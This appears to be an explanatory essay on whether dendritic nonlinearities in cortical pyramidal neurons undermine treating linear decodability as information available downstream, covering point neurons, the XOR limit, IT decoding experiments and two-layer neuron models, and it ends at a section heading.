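# Dendritic nonlinearities and the assumption that a downstream neuron is a linear readout

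## Neurons, weighted sums and what a linear decoder does

A linear decoder is a statistical tool that neuroscientists use to find out what information a group of neurons carries. They record the neurons' activity, multiply each neuron's activity by a fitted weight, add up the products, and check whether the total predicts something of interest, such as which of two pictures an animal was looking at. Many neuroscientists suppose that a neuron further along the pathway (a "downstream" neuron) also adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total is large enough. If so, a single downstream neuron could extract anything that a linear decoder can extract from a brain area. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) makes this inference and notes that researchers sometimes call such information "explicit". The assumption is still common. *Latent computing by biological neural networks*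 (2025), for example, describes linear information as what downstream neurons may readily access through simple synaptic projections.

A neuron receives most of its inputs on branched structures called dendrites. Inputs that meet on a dendrite can strengthen or weaken one another before they reach the place where firing starts, so the assumption that the neuron is a linear readout can fail. Researchers who study transformers, the networks behind current language models, similarly argue that features are linear because the network reads them linearly, and their argument has similar weak points.

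### From synapse to spike

Most of the evidence concerns pyramidal neurons, which are abundant in the cerebral cortex of nearly every mammal. Spruston (2008) describes their common structure. Several short basal dendrites grow from the base of the cell body, or soma, and usually one large apical dendrite rises from its top and ends in a tuft of finer branches. A single axon carries the cell's output from the soma to other neurons. Neurons connect at synapses, and most of the excitatory synapses on pyramidal neurons are on spines, the thousands of tiny protrusions that cover the dendrites.

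A signal arrives as a spike, or action potential, which is a brief all-or-none electrical pulse. At an excitatory synapse, the spike releases a chemical, usually glutamate, that opens channels in the receiving membrane. Current flows in and briefly raises the local voltage. This rise is an excitatory postsynaptic potential, or EPSP. The current spreads along the dendrite towards the soma, leaking away as it goes. If enough of it arrives at once, the cell fires a spike down its axon.

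In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) built detailed computer models of six cells from the human temporal cortex. A single input raised the voltage by about 12.7 millivolts at the head of the spine, 9.7 at its base and only 0.3 at the soma. The threshold for a spike is usually about 20 millivolts above the resting voltage, so one input alone barely moves the soma towards it. In the models, about 134 of a cell's roughly 30,000 synapses had to be active together to give an even chance of an output spike.

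### The point neuron

The standard simplification of all this is older than most of the physiology. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described the nervous system as a net of neurons "each having a soma and an axon", and left out dendrites. A neuron in their calculus fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a fraction of a millisecond, wherever on the neuron they lie. A single active inhibitory synapse vetoes firing. They also proved that one could replace this veto with a rule under which each inhibitory synapse only raises the threshold, though this requires some rewiring and changes the timing, so their logic did not depend on which rule they chose.

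*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a hypothetical machine in which a unit fires if the sum of its excitatory impulses minus the sum of its inhibitory impulses equals or exceeds a threshold. Units also have an adjustable "value" that sets how effective their impulses are, and the machine learns by changing these values.

In modern notation the result is the point neuron:

y = 1 if w·x ≥ θ, else 0

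Here x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the input activities, w = (w₁, …, wₙ) lists their weights, w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and θ is the threshold. The name fits because the model has no spatial extent, so every input arrives at the same place. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) write in *Local processors* that modern AI systems still rely almost exclusively on this model, with a graded output function in place of the hard threshold.

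### A linear decoder has the same form

An experiment on reading shows how close the match is. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, showed 308 four-letter English words and 308 nonsense strings to macaques that had never had any training with letters. They recorded from 510 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system, and fitted a logistic regression to tell words from nonsense. Logistic regression gives the probability of "word" as

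p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x now holds the recorded firing rates and b is a fitted offset. The decoder picks whichever class is more probable. Since p reaches one half exactly when w·x + b reaches zero, it answers "word" whenever w·x ≥ −b. Put θ = −b and this is the point neuron's formula. Rajalingham and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, likening the weights to synaptic strengths and the decision boundary to a spiking threshold.

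The decoder was right 76% of the time on strings not used to fit it, compared with 50% for guessing. A decoder fitted the same way to 277 sites in V4, IT's main source of input, was right 57% of the time. About 250 IT sites were enough to match the median score (72%) of baboons that had learned the task in an earlier study, so the smaller number of V4 sites doesn't explain the gap.

The decoder resembles a neuron only in form, however, because it used firing rates averaged over repeated presentations of each string and pooled from sites across animals, and no neuron has access to either. *Reading-out task variables as a low-dimensional reconstruction of neural spike trains* stays closer to the biology by weighting individual spikes as they occur. Its model treats the decoding weights as synapses onto a hypothetical read-out neuron and the running total as the sum of that neuron's postsynaptic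 potentials, but it still assumes that these potentials add linearly.

### What no weighted sum can do

Two classes of input patterns are linearly separable when some choice of weights and threshold puts every pattern in one class at or above the threshold and every pattern in the other below it. With two inputs that are each on or off, the four possible patterns are the corners of a square, and the condition w·x = θ is a straight line across it. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* (Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues, 2015) gives the simplest cases. With both weights set to 1, a threshold of 2 yields AND, which is true only when both inputs are active, and a threshold of 1 yields OR, which is true when at least one is.

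Exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of the two inputs is active, and no straight line cuts off the right corners. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a point neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ did compute XOR. Then all of the following would hold:

- With both inputs silent it must not fire, so 0 < θ.
- With only the first input active it must fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second input active it must fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
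- With both active it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two conditions for single inputs gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must then exceed θ. But the condition for the pair requires w₁ + w₂ to stay below θ, so no such neuron exists.

The proof also holds for negative weights, so adding inhibitory inputs doesn't help. A graded output doesn't help either, as long as it never falls as the total rises. The proof doesn't apply to a unit whose output rises and then falls again. With both weights at 1, such a unit could respond to a total of 1 and stay quiet at 0 and 2. Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues mentioned this exception in 2015 but set it aside because nobody had described such a response experimentally.

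Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, 14 are linearly separable, and XOR is one of the two exceptions. With four inputs, however, a point neuron can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions, or under 3%. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in their 1969 book on perceptrons. According to Lehigh University's exhibit page on the book, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, their criticisms made neural networks unpopular for a while.

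A network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, can compute XOR. One hidden unit computes OR and another computes AND. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's activity from the OR unit's and fires if the result is at least 1. It therefore fires when one input is active (1 − 0 = 1) but not when both are (1 − 1 = 0).

Suppose a brain area has just two neurons, each signalling one of two inputs. A linear decoder cannot recover the XOR of the inputs from these neurons, even though their activity fully determines it. If the area also has a third neuron that fires only when both inputs are present, a linear decoder can recover XOR with the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 1. The third neuron adds no information, because its activity follows from that of the other two, but it puts the information in a format that a linear decoder can use.

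### How real dendrites depart from the sum

A point neuron model can account for the voltage lost between synapse and soma by giving distant synapses smaller weights. Spruston describes a simulated hippocampal cell in which a synapse far out on the dendrites produced about 13 millivolts locally but 0.014 millivolts at the soma, while an identical synapse on the soma produced 0.27 millivolts. But a fixed weight cannot account for an effect that depends on which other synapses are active.

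Physiologists test for such effects by activating several synapses one at a time and adding the responses to get an expected voltage. They then activate the same synapses together and record the observed voltage. Summation is linear if the two agree, supralinear if the observed voltage is larger than expected, and sublinear if it is smaller. In brain slices, they commonly activate synapses by glutamate uncaging, in which pulses of light free glutamate from an inert compound at chosen spots on the dendrite. To activate the synapses together, they typically deliver the pulses within about a millisecond of each other.

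Synapses can sum sublinearly without any special machinery, because the current through an open synapse is proportional to the driving force, the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which the current would stop. One active synapse narrows that gap for its neighbours. In a patch of membrane with a leak conductance of 1 unit and a driving force at rest of 70 millivolts, a steady synaptic conductance of 0.1 raises the voltage by 70 × 0.1/1.1, or about 6.4 millivolts. Two such synapses raise it by 70 × 0.2/1.2, or about 11.7 millivolts, whereas addition predicts 12.7. The shortfall is larger in thin dendrites, where each input changes the local voltage more. Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues cite recordings from cerebellar interneurons in which as few as two active synapses summed sublinearly on the same dendrite, while synapses on separate dendrites summed linearly. A synapse's position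 on the neuron therefore matters, contrary to the 1943 assumption.

Supralinear summation comes from channels that pass more inward current as the voltage around them rises. If enough of them open, the extra current opens still more, producing a dendritic spike. Hu and colleagues classify these spikes by the current that drives them. Sodium spikes rise and decay within milliseconds and can start throughout the dendritic tree. Calcium spikes start in the apical dendrite, last for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and can make the soma fire a burst. NMDA spikes depend on the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor whose pore is blocked by a magnesium ion at rest. The receptor passes current only when glutamate is present and the surrounding membrane is already depolarised (shifted upwards from its resting voltage), which drives the magnesium out. Neighbouring inputs therefore reinforce one another.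 An NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along its branch. In the human cell models of Eyal and colleagues, about 20 synapses active together on one branch were enough to trigger an NMDA spike, and a single cell could support around 25 such spikes independently. This helps explain why some theorists came to model each branch as a separate threshold unit.

How much of this reaches the output is less clear. It depends partly on the cell type. *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* contrasts hippocampal pyramidal cells, whose dendrites are strongly supralinear, with granule cells in the neighbouring dentate gyrus, which sum their inputs almost linearly. More recently, Griesius, Richardson and Kullmann (2025), in *Supralinear dendritic integration in murine dendrite-targeting interneurons*, found supralinear dendrites in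 a class of inhibitory cells in mice. The threshold at the soma also matters. Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues point out that a neuron with a low enough threshold fires while its dendrites are still in their linear range, so it behaves like a point neuron even if stronger input could make its dendrites nonlinear.

*Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* states that the linearity assumption "has long been known to be false", though it remains common in network models and in people's mental picture of a neuron. The 76% that Rajalingham and colleagues obtained from IT is a sound measurement of what a weighted sum can extract from those recordings. But if real neurons are not point neurons, it is unclear what a linear decoder's success shows about the neurons that receive IT's output.

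## The case for treating linear decodability as usable information

Vision researchers adopted linear decoders to deal with the problem that the eye's output already contains all the information about a scene that the rest of the visual system can act on. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) gave what became a standard account of this problem. About 100 million photoreceptors respond to each glimpse, and about a million retinal ganglion cells send the result to the brain. If each ganglion cell's firing rate is one coordinate, a glimpse is a single point in a million-dimensional space. One face seen at different angles, sizes and positions produces many points, which together form a curved surface called the object's manifold. The manifolds of two faces normally don't cross, so the retina's activity determines which face is present. But they are folded together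 like two crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat boundary separates them.

Suppose two neurons have activities x₁ and x₂, measured as departures from their averages. One object produces patterns on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and another produces patterns on a circle of radius 2. Any straight line with the whole outer circle on one side also has the inner circle on that side, so no threshold on a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can tell the objects apart. A third neuron with activity x₁² + x₂² would have activity 1 for the first object and 4 for the second, so a threshold of 2.5 would separate them. DiCarlo and Cox call this kind of change in representation "untangling" and argue that it is the main job of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT.

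None of these areas can add information about the object. Let S be the object shown, R the retina's response, and Z the activity of a later area that depends on S only through R. Then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; R)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, accordingly describe the ventral stream as reformatting information, not creating it.

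This makes an unrestricted decoder useless for finding out what later areas contribute. With enough data, a decoder that could compute any function would recognise objects from the retina at least as well as from IT, because it could do the untangling itself. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for artificial networks used as models of the brain. If researchers read a layer with a highly specialised network, they may not be able to tell whether good performance comes from the model or the readout. A later theorem about unrestricted alignment maps in neural networks has a similar implication.

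So we have to choose a limit on what the decoder can compute. DiCarlo and Cox concede that recognition can be described either as a very complicated decision applied to the retina or as a series of transformations followed by a simple decision, and that the difference is "largely terminology". They prefer the second description because it fits the layout of the ventral stream, and because a single neuron could make the simple decision with "a thresholded sum over weighted synapses".

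### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the reasoning is:

1. A downstream neuron can compute a thresholded weighted sum of its inputs.
2. It can receive input from enough of the neurons in an area, through synapses with the right weights.
3. What one neuron can extract needs no further processing before the brain can use it.
4. Therefore, when a linear decoder can extract a variable from an area, that variable is available to the next stage.

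Supporters of the view have stated each step of the argument. DiCarlo and colleagues write that one can think of the decoder's boundary as approximating a higher-order neuron that "looks down" on the population. In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas set a condition on connections, restricting their claim to a neuron that receives "input from a sufficient portion of the pattern". Misaki and colleagues make the step from one neuron to usability in a 2010 paper, quoted in *Decoding the Brain* by Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017). They call linearly decodable information "directly available" because a single unit could read it out in one step.

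Supporters use the word "explicit" in two ways. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, who cite Kriegeskorte's 2011 paper *Pattern-Information Analysis* among others, information is explicit if downstream neurons can read it directly. A 2013 paper by Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, which Ritchie and colleagues also quote, defines a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out. This second definition assumes that downstream neurons are linear readouts, while the first leaves open what they can do.

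The premise about connections needs a qualification, because a linear decoder can give any neuron a negative weight, but the pyramidal cells that carry a cortical area's output are excitatory. To subtract the activity of one of these cells, the brain has to route its signal through an inhibitory neuron, which is a small extra step.

The premise about the neuron is only that it *can* compute a weighted sum. Nonlinear dendrites do not necessarily undermine this, since a neuron that can do more than add may still be able to add. The premise would fail only if dendrites prevented the neuron from adding, for instance if inputs on the same branch always distorted one another's effect.

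But research on untangling also relies on the converse, that information a linear decoder cannot extract is not yet available to the next stage. The claim that the retina and V1 lack object identity in a usable form depends on it. The converse doesn't follow from the numbered premises. It requires the stronger claim that a neuron can compute only thresholded weighted sums, and dendritic nonlinearities put that claim in doubt.

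### Reading objects from inferior temporal cortex

Both reviews rely on an experiment that Hung, Kreiman and colleagues reported in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2005). They showed two macaques 77 greyscale pictures from eight categories: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, white boxes, and cats and dogs. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a central point. Each picture appeared at least ten times, for 93 milliseconds each time, followed by a blank of the same length. Electrodes recorded spikes from small clusters of neurons at more than 300 sites in IT, one site at a time.

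For each presentation, Hung and colleagues counted the spikes at every site in four windows of 50 milliseconds, starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. With 256 sites this gives 1,024 numbers. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a flat boundary between two classes so as to leave a wide margin on both sides. They trained one for each category against all the others, and took the category whose classifier gave the largest output. To identify individual objects they did the same with 77 classifiers. In both cases they trained on 70% of the presentations and tested on the rest:

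| Task | Guessing | 100 sites | 256 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (8 options) | 12.5% | 81% | 94% |
| Individual object (77 options) | 1.3% | 49% | 72% |

Hung and colleagues' classifiers worked from one presentation at a time, unlike the word decoder of Rajalingham and colleagues. Hung and colleagues concluded that real downstream neurons could in theory match this single-trial performance by computing a weighted sum of spikes.

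The classifier's accuracy somewhat overstates what a point neuron could read out. The researchers assembled the 256-site pattern from sites they had recorded separately, so no monkey ever produced it on a single trial. They regard their figures as a lower bound because correlations between neurons may carry extra information, but noise that neurons share can also make a population harder to read. The classifier could also weight the same site differently in each of the four time windows, which a point neuron with fixed synapses can't do. Choosing the largest of eight or 77 outputs takes a further step after the weighted sums. But the classifiers didn't need changing weights to perform well. Using a single window of 12.5 milliseconds, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they still got the category right 70% of the time, although a site fired only 0.18 spikes in that window on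 average.

Success on the pictures used to train a decoder would not show untangling, because any two pictures produce different patterns even in the retina. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder trained on particular cats and dogs should therefore recognise the same pictures again from retinal activity. A better test uses new pictures. When Hung and colleagues trained the category classifiers on 70% of the pictures and tested them on the other 30%, accuracy was only slightly lower. They also recorded from 71 further sites while showing the pictures at half size, at double size, or shifted sideways by 2 or 4 degrees of visual angle. Classifiers trained at one size and position lost less than 10% of their accuracy at the others.

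The same population also gave coarse information about an object's size and position, whatever the object was. This matters to DiCarlo and Cox because it suggests that IT keeps more than identity. They describe IT's manifolds as flattened and aligned with one another, so that one downstream neuron could read out an object's identity while another reads out its position by weighting the same inputs differently.

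The early evidence that areas before IT do worse was thin. Hung and colleagues compared IT with units in a computer model of the visual system, not with recordings from V1. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated the difference using two faces and 500 simulated neurons for each area. The faces were tangled in the simulated V1 and could be separated in the simulated IT. But DiCarlo and Cox had given the simulated IT neurons tuning similar to that of real ones, and they said that nobody yet knew how to produce such responses from actual images. By 2012, DiCarlo and colleagues could cite several sets of recordings in which IT outperformed earlier areas. The gap that Rajalingham and colleagues later found between IT and V4 is consistent with those recordings.

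Hung and colleagues also tried classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. A linear classifier can score a new pattern x by comparing it with each training pattern xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ (x · xᵢ) + b

where the cᵢ and b are fitted numbers. The nonlinear versions replace x · xᵢ with some other measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of the distance between the two patterns. With more than 64 sites, these did no better than the linear classifier. DiCarlo and Cox take this, along with the failure of the same classifiers on simulated V1 activity, to show that the credit belongs to IT's format and not to the classifier.

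This is reasonable, but the tie between linear and nonlinear classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems. With ten presentations per picture, the training set holds 539 examples of 1,024 numbers each, and a nonlinear classifier could easily miss curved structure in so little data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also argue that two classes can be called linearly separable in the brain only if accuracy is high enough to attribute the remaining errors to measurement noise. An accuracy of 94% comes fairly close to that standard, but at 72% it is hard to tell whether the errors come from noise, too few sites or a code that a flat boundary doesn't fit.

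### Three reasons for choosing a linear decoder

Hung and colleagues say they used the linear support vector machine because cortex could easily implement it. Others prefer linear decoders because they are simple and hard to overfit, or because they allow fair comparisons between areas. People often give these reasons together, but only the one about what cortex can implement depends on how dendrites work.

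Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat that appeal more flexibly than most. They recommend decoding operations "that single neurons can implement", and they include simple nonlinear ones such as radial basis functions. A radial basis unit responds most strongly to one preferred pattern c and less to patterns further from it:

φ(x) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − c‖ is the distance between the two patterns and σ sets how quickly the response falls off. In the example of the two circles, such a unit centred on the origin, with a suitable threshold, separates the objects without a third neuron. On this version of the view, information is usable if one neuron can read it, and a linear decoder is a convenient approximation to what a neuron can read. If physiologists show that neurons can do more, applying the same standard will require a different decoder.

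Allowing radial basis units, however, doesn't cover everything a dendrite might do. One such unit, followed by a threshold, cannot compute XOR. For any centre, the squared distances to two opposite corners of a square have the same sum as the squared distances to the other two. The unit's centre therefore cannot be closer to both patterns with one active input than to either of the remaining patterns.

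The argument from simplicity is about overfitting and does not depend on how neurons work. A flexible decoder trained on little data can fit chance patterns in the training set. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong warned in 2005, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that the results of nonlinear methods might reflect the tuning of the analysis algorithm rather than the tuning of units in the brain. But linear decoders overfit too, because they have one weight for every input. With 539 examples and 1,024 inputs, a linear decoder can fit almost any labelling of the training set, which is why Hung and colleagues needed regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The usual safeguard, testing on new data, also works for nonlinear decoders.

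A nonlinear decoder could also learn to perform the ventral stream's computation itself. If it then recognised new objects from retinal activity, in new positions and under new lighting, it would not be overfitting. Testing on new data can't show that the decoder is doing this computation, so the case for limiting it has to rest on something other than overfitting.

The remaining reason is that a fixed decoder makes brain areas comparable. If the same kind of classifier succeeds on IT and fails on an equally large population from V1, the classifier can't explain the difference. DiCarlo and colleagues propose using this comparison to measure how far each visual area has untangled objects. Any fixed class of decoders would work, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one area contains only x₁ and x₂ from the two-circle example, recorded cleanly, while another contains a noisy version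 of x₁² + x₂². A linear decoder does better on the second area, but a decoder that can square its inputs does better on the first. Both rankings are valid, and which one matters for the brain depends on what the next neurons can compute. Ivanova and colleagues have since argued for grading decoders by their complexity instead.

### Availability and use

Ritchie and colleagues object to a wider inference, which they call the "decoder's dictum", that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They grant that linear classifiers are biologically plausible but deny that this makes them a conservative test. They call these classifiers "informationally greedy" because the classifiers will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

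Most of their examples come from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from V1, although a typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres across and the columns of neurons that prefer different orientations are only about 2 millimetres wide in humans. Uneven sampling of the columns by the voxels may explain this, or the classifier may pick up a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity at the edges of the stimulus. These explanations have little to do with how V1's neurons encode orientation, even though V1 does encode it.

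Motion is a harder case for using linear decoding to measure information. Most neurons in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, respond selectively to its direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet one MRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite reported decoding accuracy of 86% for V1 and 65% for V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by linear decoding would therefore put them in the wrong order. Failure to decode can also mislead. Single-neuron recordings show that the macaque's anterior face patches strongly represent face identity, but a comparison study could not decode it there with MRI.

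A defender of the readout argument can reply that its conclusion is weaker than the dictum. The conclusion is only that information is available to the next stage, which may or may not use it. Hung and colleagues made the same reservation, writing that their results did not imply that the brain relies only on IT or uses their decoding schemes.

Ritchie and colleagues anticipate this and deny that decoding shows even that information is "usable". For MRI they have a good case. No neuron receives voxels as input, and the signal reflects blood flow as well as neural activity. If each voxel were simply a sum of the activity inside it, a weighted sum of voxels would also be a weighted sum of neurons, and in principle one cell could compute it. But that cell would need connections from across the whole region, with weights that follow the scanner's grid. Spike recordings are different because downstream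 neurons do receive spikes. About 100 IT sites were enough to decode categories with 81% accuracy, and a pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses. For spike recordings, then, the weaker claim that the information is usable survives the objection, provided that some neuron has the right connections and can learn the right weights.

Evidence about whether the brain uses decodable information has to come from behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an early MRI study in which people judged the shapes of objects. Researchers could decode the category of shape from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a probable human counterpart of IT. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could decode it only on trials that people got right. In early visual cortex, decoding was similar on correct and incorrect trials, which suggests that people's answers did not depend on the decodable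 information there.

Ritchie and colleagues favour experiments that use the decoder to predict behaviour in more detail. The distance of an activity pattern x from a linear decoder's boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If the brain decides in a similar way, patterns near the boundary should be harder to classify and take longer. In two studies of object recognition, one using MRI and the other using magnetic recordings from outside the head, people responded faster when the pattern lay further from the boundary. DiCarlo and colleagues also cite work in which simple weighted sums of neural activity in IT accounted for human performance across a wide range of recognition tasks.

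These findings make it more plausible that the brain reads object identity roughly as a linear decoder does, but they don't establish how many neurons the readout takes. A readout that looks linear at the scale of a whole brain area could come from one neuron that sums its inputs, or from many neurons that each respond nonlinearly to a small share of those inputs.

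## The case that dendritic branches make one neuron a two-layer network

Since the 1980s some theorists have argued that a single neuron contains the equivalent of a hidden layer, because each dendritic branch can transform its own inputs nonlinearly before the soma adds up the results. If they are right, downstream neurons may be able to use information in a brain area even when a linear decoder fails to extract it.

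### Local vetoes and clustered synapses

An early version of the idea involved inhibition. In *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree* (1983), Koch, Poggio and Torre simulated a ganglion cell from the cat's retina to find out when an inhibitory synapse can cancel excitatory input. The dendrites were passive, with no channels that open or close with voltage. The inhibitory synapses opened channels whose current stops near the resting voltage, so they barely affected a resting cell. But once excitation had raised the local voltage, the open channels let charge leak away. In the patch of membrane from the earlier example, an inhibitory conductance of 10 would cut the effect of one excitatory synapse from about 6.4 millivolts to 70 × 0.1/11.1, or about 0.6 millivolts.

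In McCulloch and Pitts's calculus, an active inhibitory synapse prevents the whole neuron from firing, wherever the synapse is. The veto that Koch and colleagues studied can silence one part of the dendritic tree without silencing the rest. It requires, among other things, a large inhibitory conductance (around 50 nanosiemens at its peak) and suitable timing and locations.

Excitatory synapses can also change one another's effect. In Bartlett Mel's simulation of a cortical pyramidal cell with many NMDA receptors, 100 active synapses were more effective at firing the cell when they were in 20 groups of five than when they were at random places. An NMDA synapse became up to three times more effective when the membrane around it was already 30 to 40 millivolts above rest, so synapses in a group increased one another's effect.

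Mel, in *The Clusteron* (1992), reduced this behaviour to an abstract neuron with one long dendrite. Synapse i contributes

aᵢ = wᵢxᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

where the sum covers synapse i itself and its neighbours within a fixed distance. The cell body adds up the contributions and applies a threshold. With all weights at 1, a synapse that is active alone contributes 1. Five active neighbours contribute 5 each, or 25 together. A hundred active synapses in 20 such groups contribute 500 in total, compared with 100 if no active synapse has an active neighbour.

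Mel also gave the clusteron a learning rule. After each pass through the training patterns, every synapse with a low average contribution swapped places with another low contributor, chosen at random. Inputs that were often active together therefore tended to end up side by side. He trained a clusteron with 17,000 synapses on 1,000 random patterns, each of which activated exactly 100 synapses, and copied the resulting layout onto a detailed model of a cortical cell. The detailed cell fired about three times as many spikes for training patterns as for new random patterns. Since both kinds of pattern activated the same number of synapses, with the same average strength, the difference came from the synapses' locations. But this ratio of averages doesn't show how often the cell would classify a single pattern correctly. The clusteron is also unrealistic because a group's contribution keeps growing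 as more synapses join, whereas a real dendrite saturates.

### The two-layer formula

The two-layer neuron model gives each branch a response that can level off:

y = f( Σⱼ cⱼ g( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) )

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to branch j, which is zero if the input has no synapses there. The inner sum is the total input to branch j, and g turns that total into the branch's response. Usually g is a sigmoid, which stays low for weak input, rises steeply around a threshold and then flattens out. The coefficient cⱼ sets how strongly branch j affects the soma. The soma adds the weighted branch responses, and f converts the sum into the output y, which may be a firing rate or just whether the neuron spikes. An artificial network with one hidden layer has the same formula, with hidden units in place of branches.

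If g is linear, the extra layer disappears. With g(u) = u, the formula becomes

y = f( Σᵢ Wᵢ xᵢ ), where Wᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ wᵢⱼ

This is the point neuron, with a single weight Wᵢ for each input.

Even a nonlinear g sometimes adds no computational power. If all the inputs arrive on one branch and g never falls as its input grows, the soma reaches its threshold exactly when the branch's total input passes some fixed level, so a weighted sum still decides the output. If each branch receives only one on-or-off input, each branch has only two possible responses, and a fixed weight can reproduce the difference between them. The extra power depends on some inputs sharing a branch while others don't. A neuron with strongly nonlinear branches can therefore still add on-or-off inputs that arrive on separate branches, which supports the modest premise that a downstream neuron *can* compute a weighted sum.

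Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested the formula on a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. According to *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, the model's entry in the online library ModelDB, the simulation included several kinds of sodium, potassium and calcium current as well as NMDA receptors, and the researchers calibrated it against a wide range of recordings from brain slices. They activated dozens of synapses throughout the apical dendrites at high frequency and recorded the cell's firing rate.

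A two-layer formula could predict the firing rate. Its subunits corresponded to the several dozen long, thin branches at the ends of the cell's dendritic tree. Each had its own sigmoid, and their outputs added up in the main trunk and soma before the final threshold. A one-layer formula cannot predict a change in firing when equally effective synapses move from many branches to a few.

In a companion study of the same model, Poirazi and colleagues compared the two kinds of summation more directly, using pairs of inputs too weak to make the cell fire. They placed the inputs on the same branch or on different branches, delivered single shocks or trains of shocks at 50 per second, and measured either the peak or the average voltage. A sum of nonlinear branch responses described the results best. They also warned that seemingly innocuous choices in experimental design could affect conclusions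 about how synapses sum. This warning matters because most earlier experiments on the thin branches of pyramidal cells had found linear or sublinear summation.

However, this evidence came from a simulation. It showed that known types of channel could make a neuron behave like a two-layer network, if the model had their properties and locations right. Physiologists still had to test whether branches behave this way in living tissue.

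### Paired stimulation in rat neurons

Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested the prediction in 2004, in slices of neocortex from young rats. They placed two stimulating electrodes beside the thin dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons and recorded the voltage at the soma. Each stimulus was normally a pair of pulses 20 milliseconds apart. A calcium-sensitive dye showed which synapses each electrode had activated, usually within a stretch of dendrite 3 to 8 micrometres long. The researchers compared the response to joint stimulation with the sum of the responses to each electrode alone.

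When both sites were on the same branch and 20 to 40 micrometres apart, weak responses summed linearly. Once the combined response reached about 3.3 millivolts at the soma, summation became strongly supralinear, peaking on average at more than two and a half times the linear prediction. Still stronger stimuli summed sublinearly, usually because one site had already triggered a dendritic spike by itself and the other could add less. These three regimes form the sigmoid that the two-layer model assumes.

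Inputs to different branches summed almost linearly over most of the range. The researchers also varied the positions of the electrodes:

| Position of the two inputs | Summation at the soma |
|---|---|
| Same unbranched stretch, less than 40 µm apart | Linear, then strongly supralinear, then sublinear as the stimulus grows |
| Same stretch, 45–80 µm apart | Modestly supralinear, by about 28%, and only for stronger responses |
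| Same stretch, more than 80 µm apart | Almost linear |
| Either side of one branch point, 30–50 µm apart | Almost linear, slightly supralinear for very strong stimuli |
| Separate branches | Almost linear, slightly supralinear for very strong stimuli |

A point neuron with a curved output function cannot explain these results. In such a neuron, the combined voltage depends only on the total input. Two inputs that each produce 2 millivolts alone should produce the same combined voltage whether or not they share a branch. Polsky and colleagues found that sharing a branch could more than double the combined voltage.

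NMDA receptors were responsible for most of the effect. When the researchers blocked them, summation on a single branch became linear or sublinear in seven of ten neurons, and the supralinear part shrank by about 80% in the other three. This control also indicates that the supralinear summation was not an artifact of the two electrodes together recruiting extra incoming axons, because those axons would still have strengthened the response with NMDA receptors blocked.

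The timing of the stimuli helps explain why others had missed the effect. With single pulses instead of pairs, the threshold for supralinear summation rose from 3.3 to 5.3 millivolts and the amplification was weaker. Two inputs on the same branch reinforced each other even when they arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart, although the effect weakened with delay, especially beyond 15 to 25 milliseconds.

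*NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* describes a similar arrangement in the part of the cortex that processes smell. Inputs to the same apical dendrite combined through a sigmoid, while inputs to different dendrites interacted much less. The distance between inputs on the same dendrite made relatively little difference, so these neurons matched the idea of one function per branch more closely than the layer 5 neurons did.

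### Two functions a branched neuron can compute

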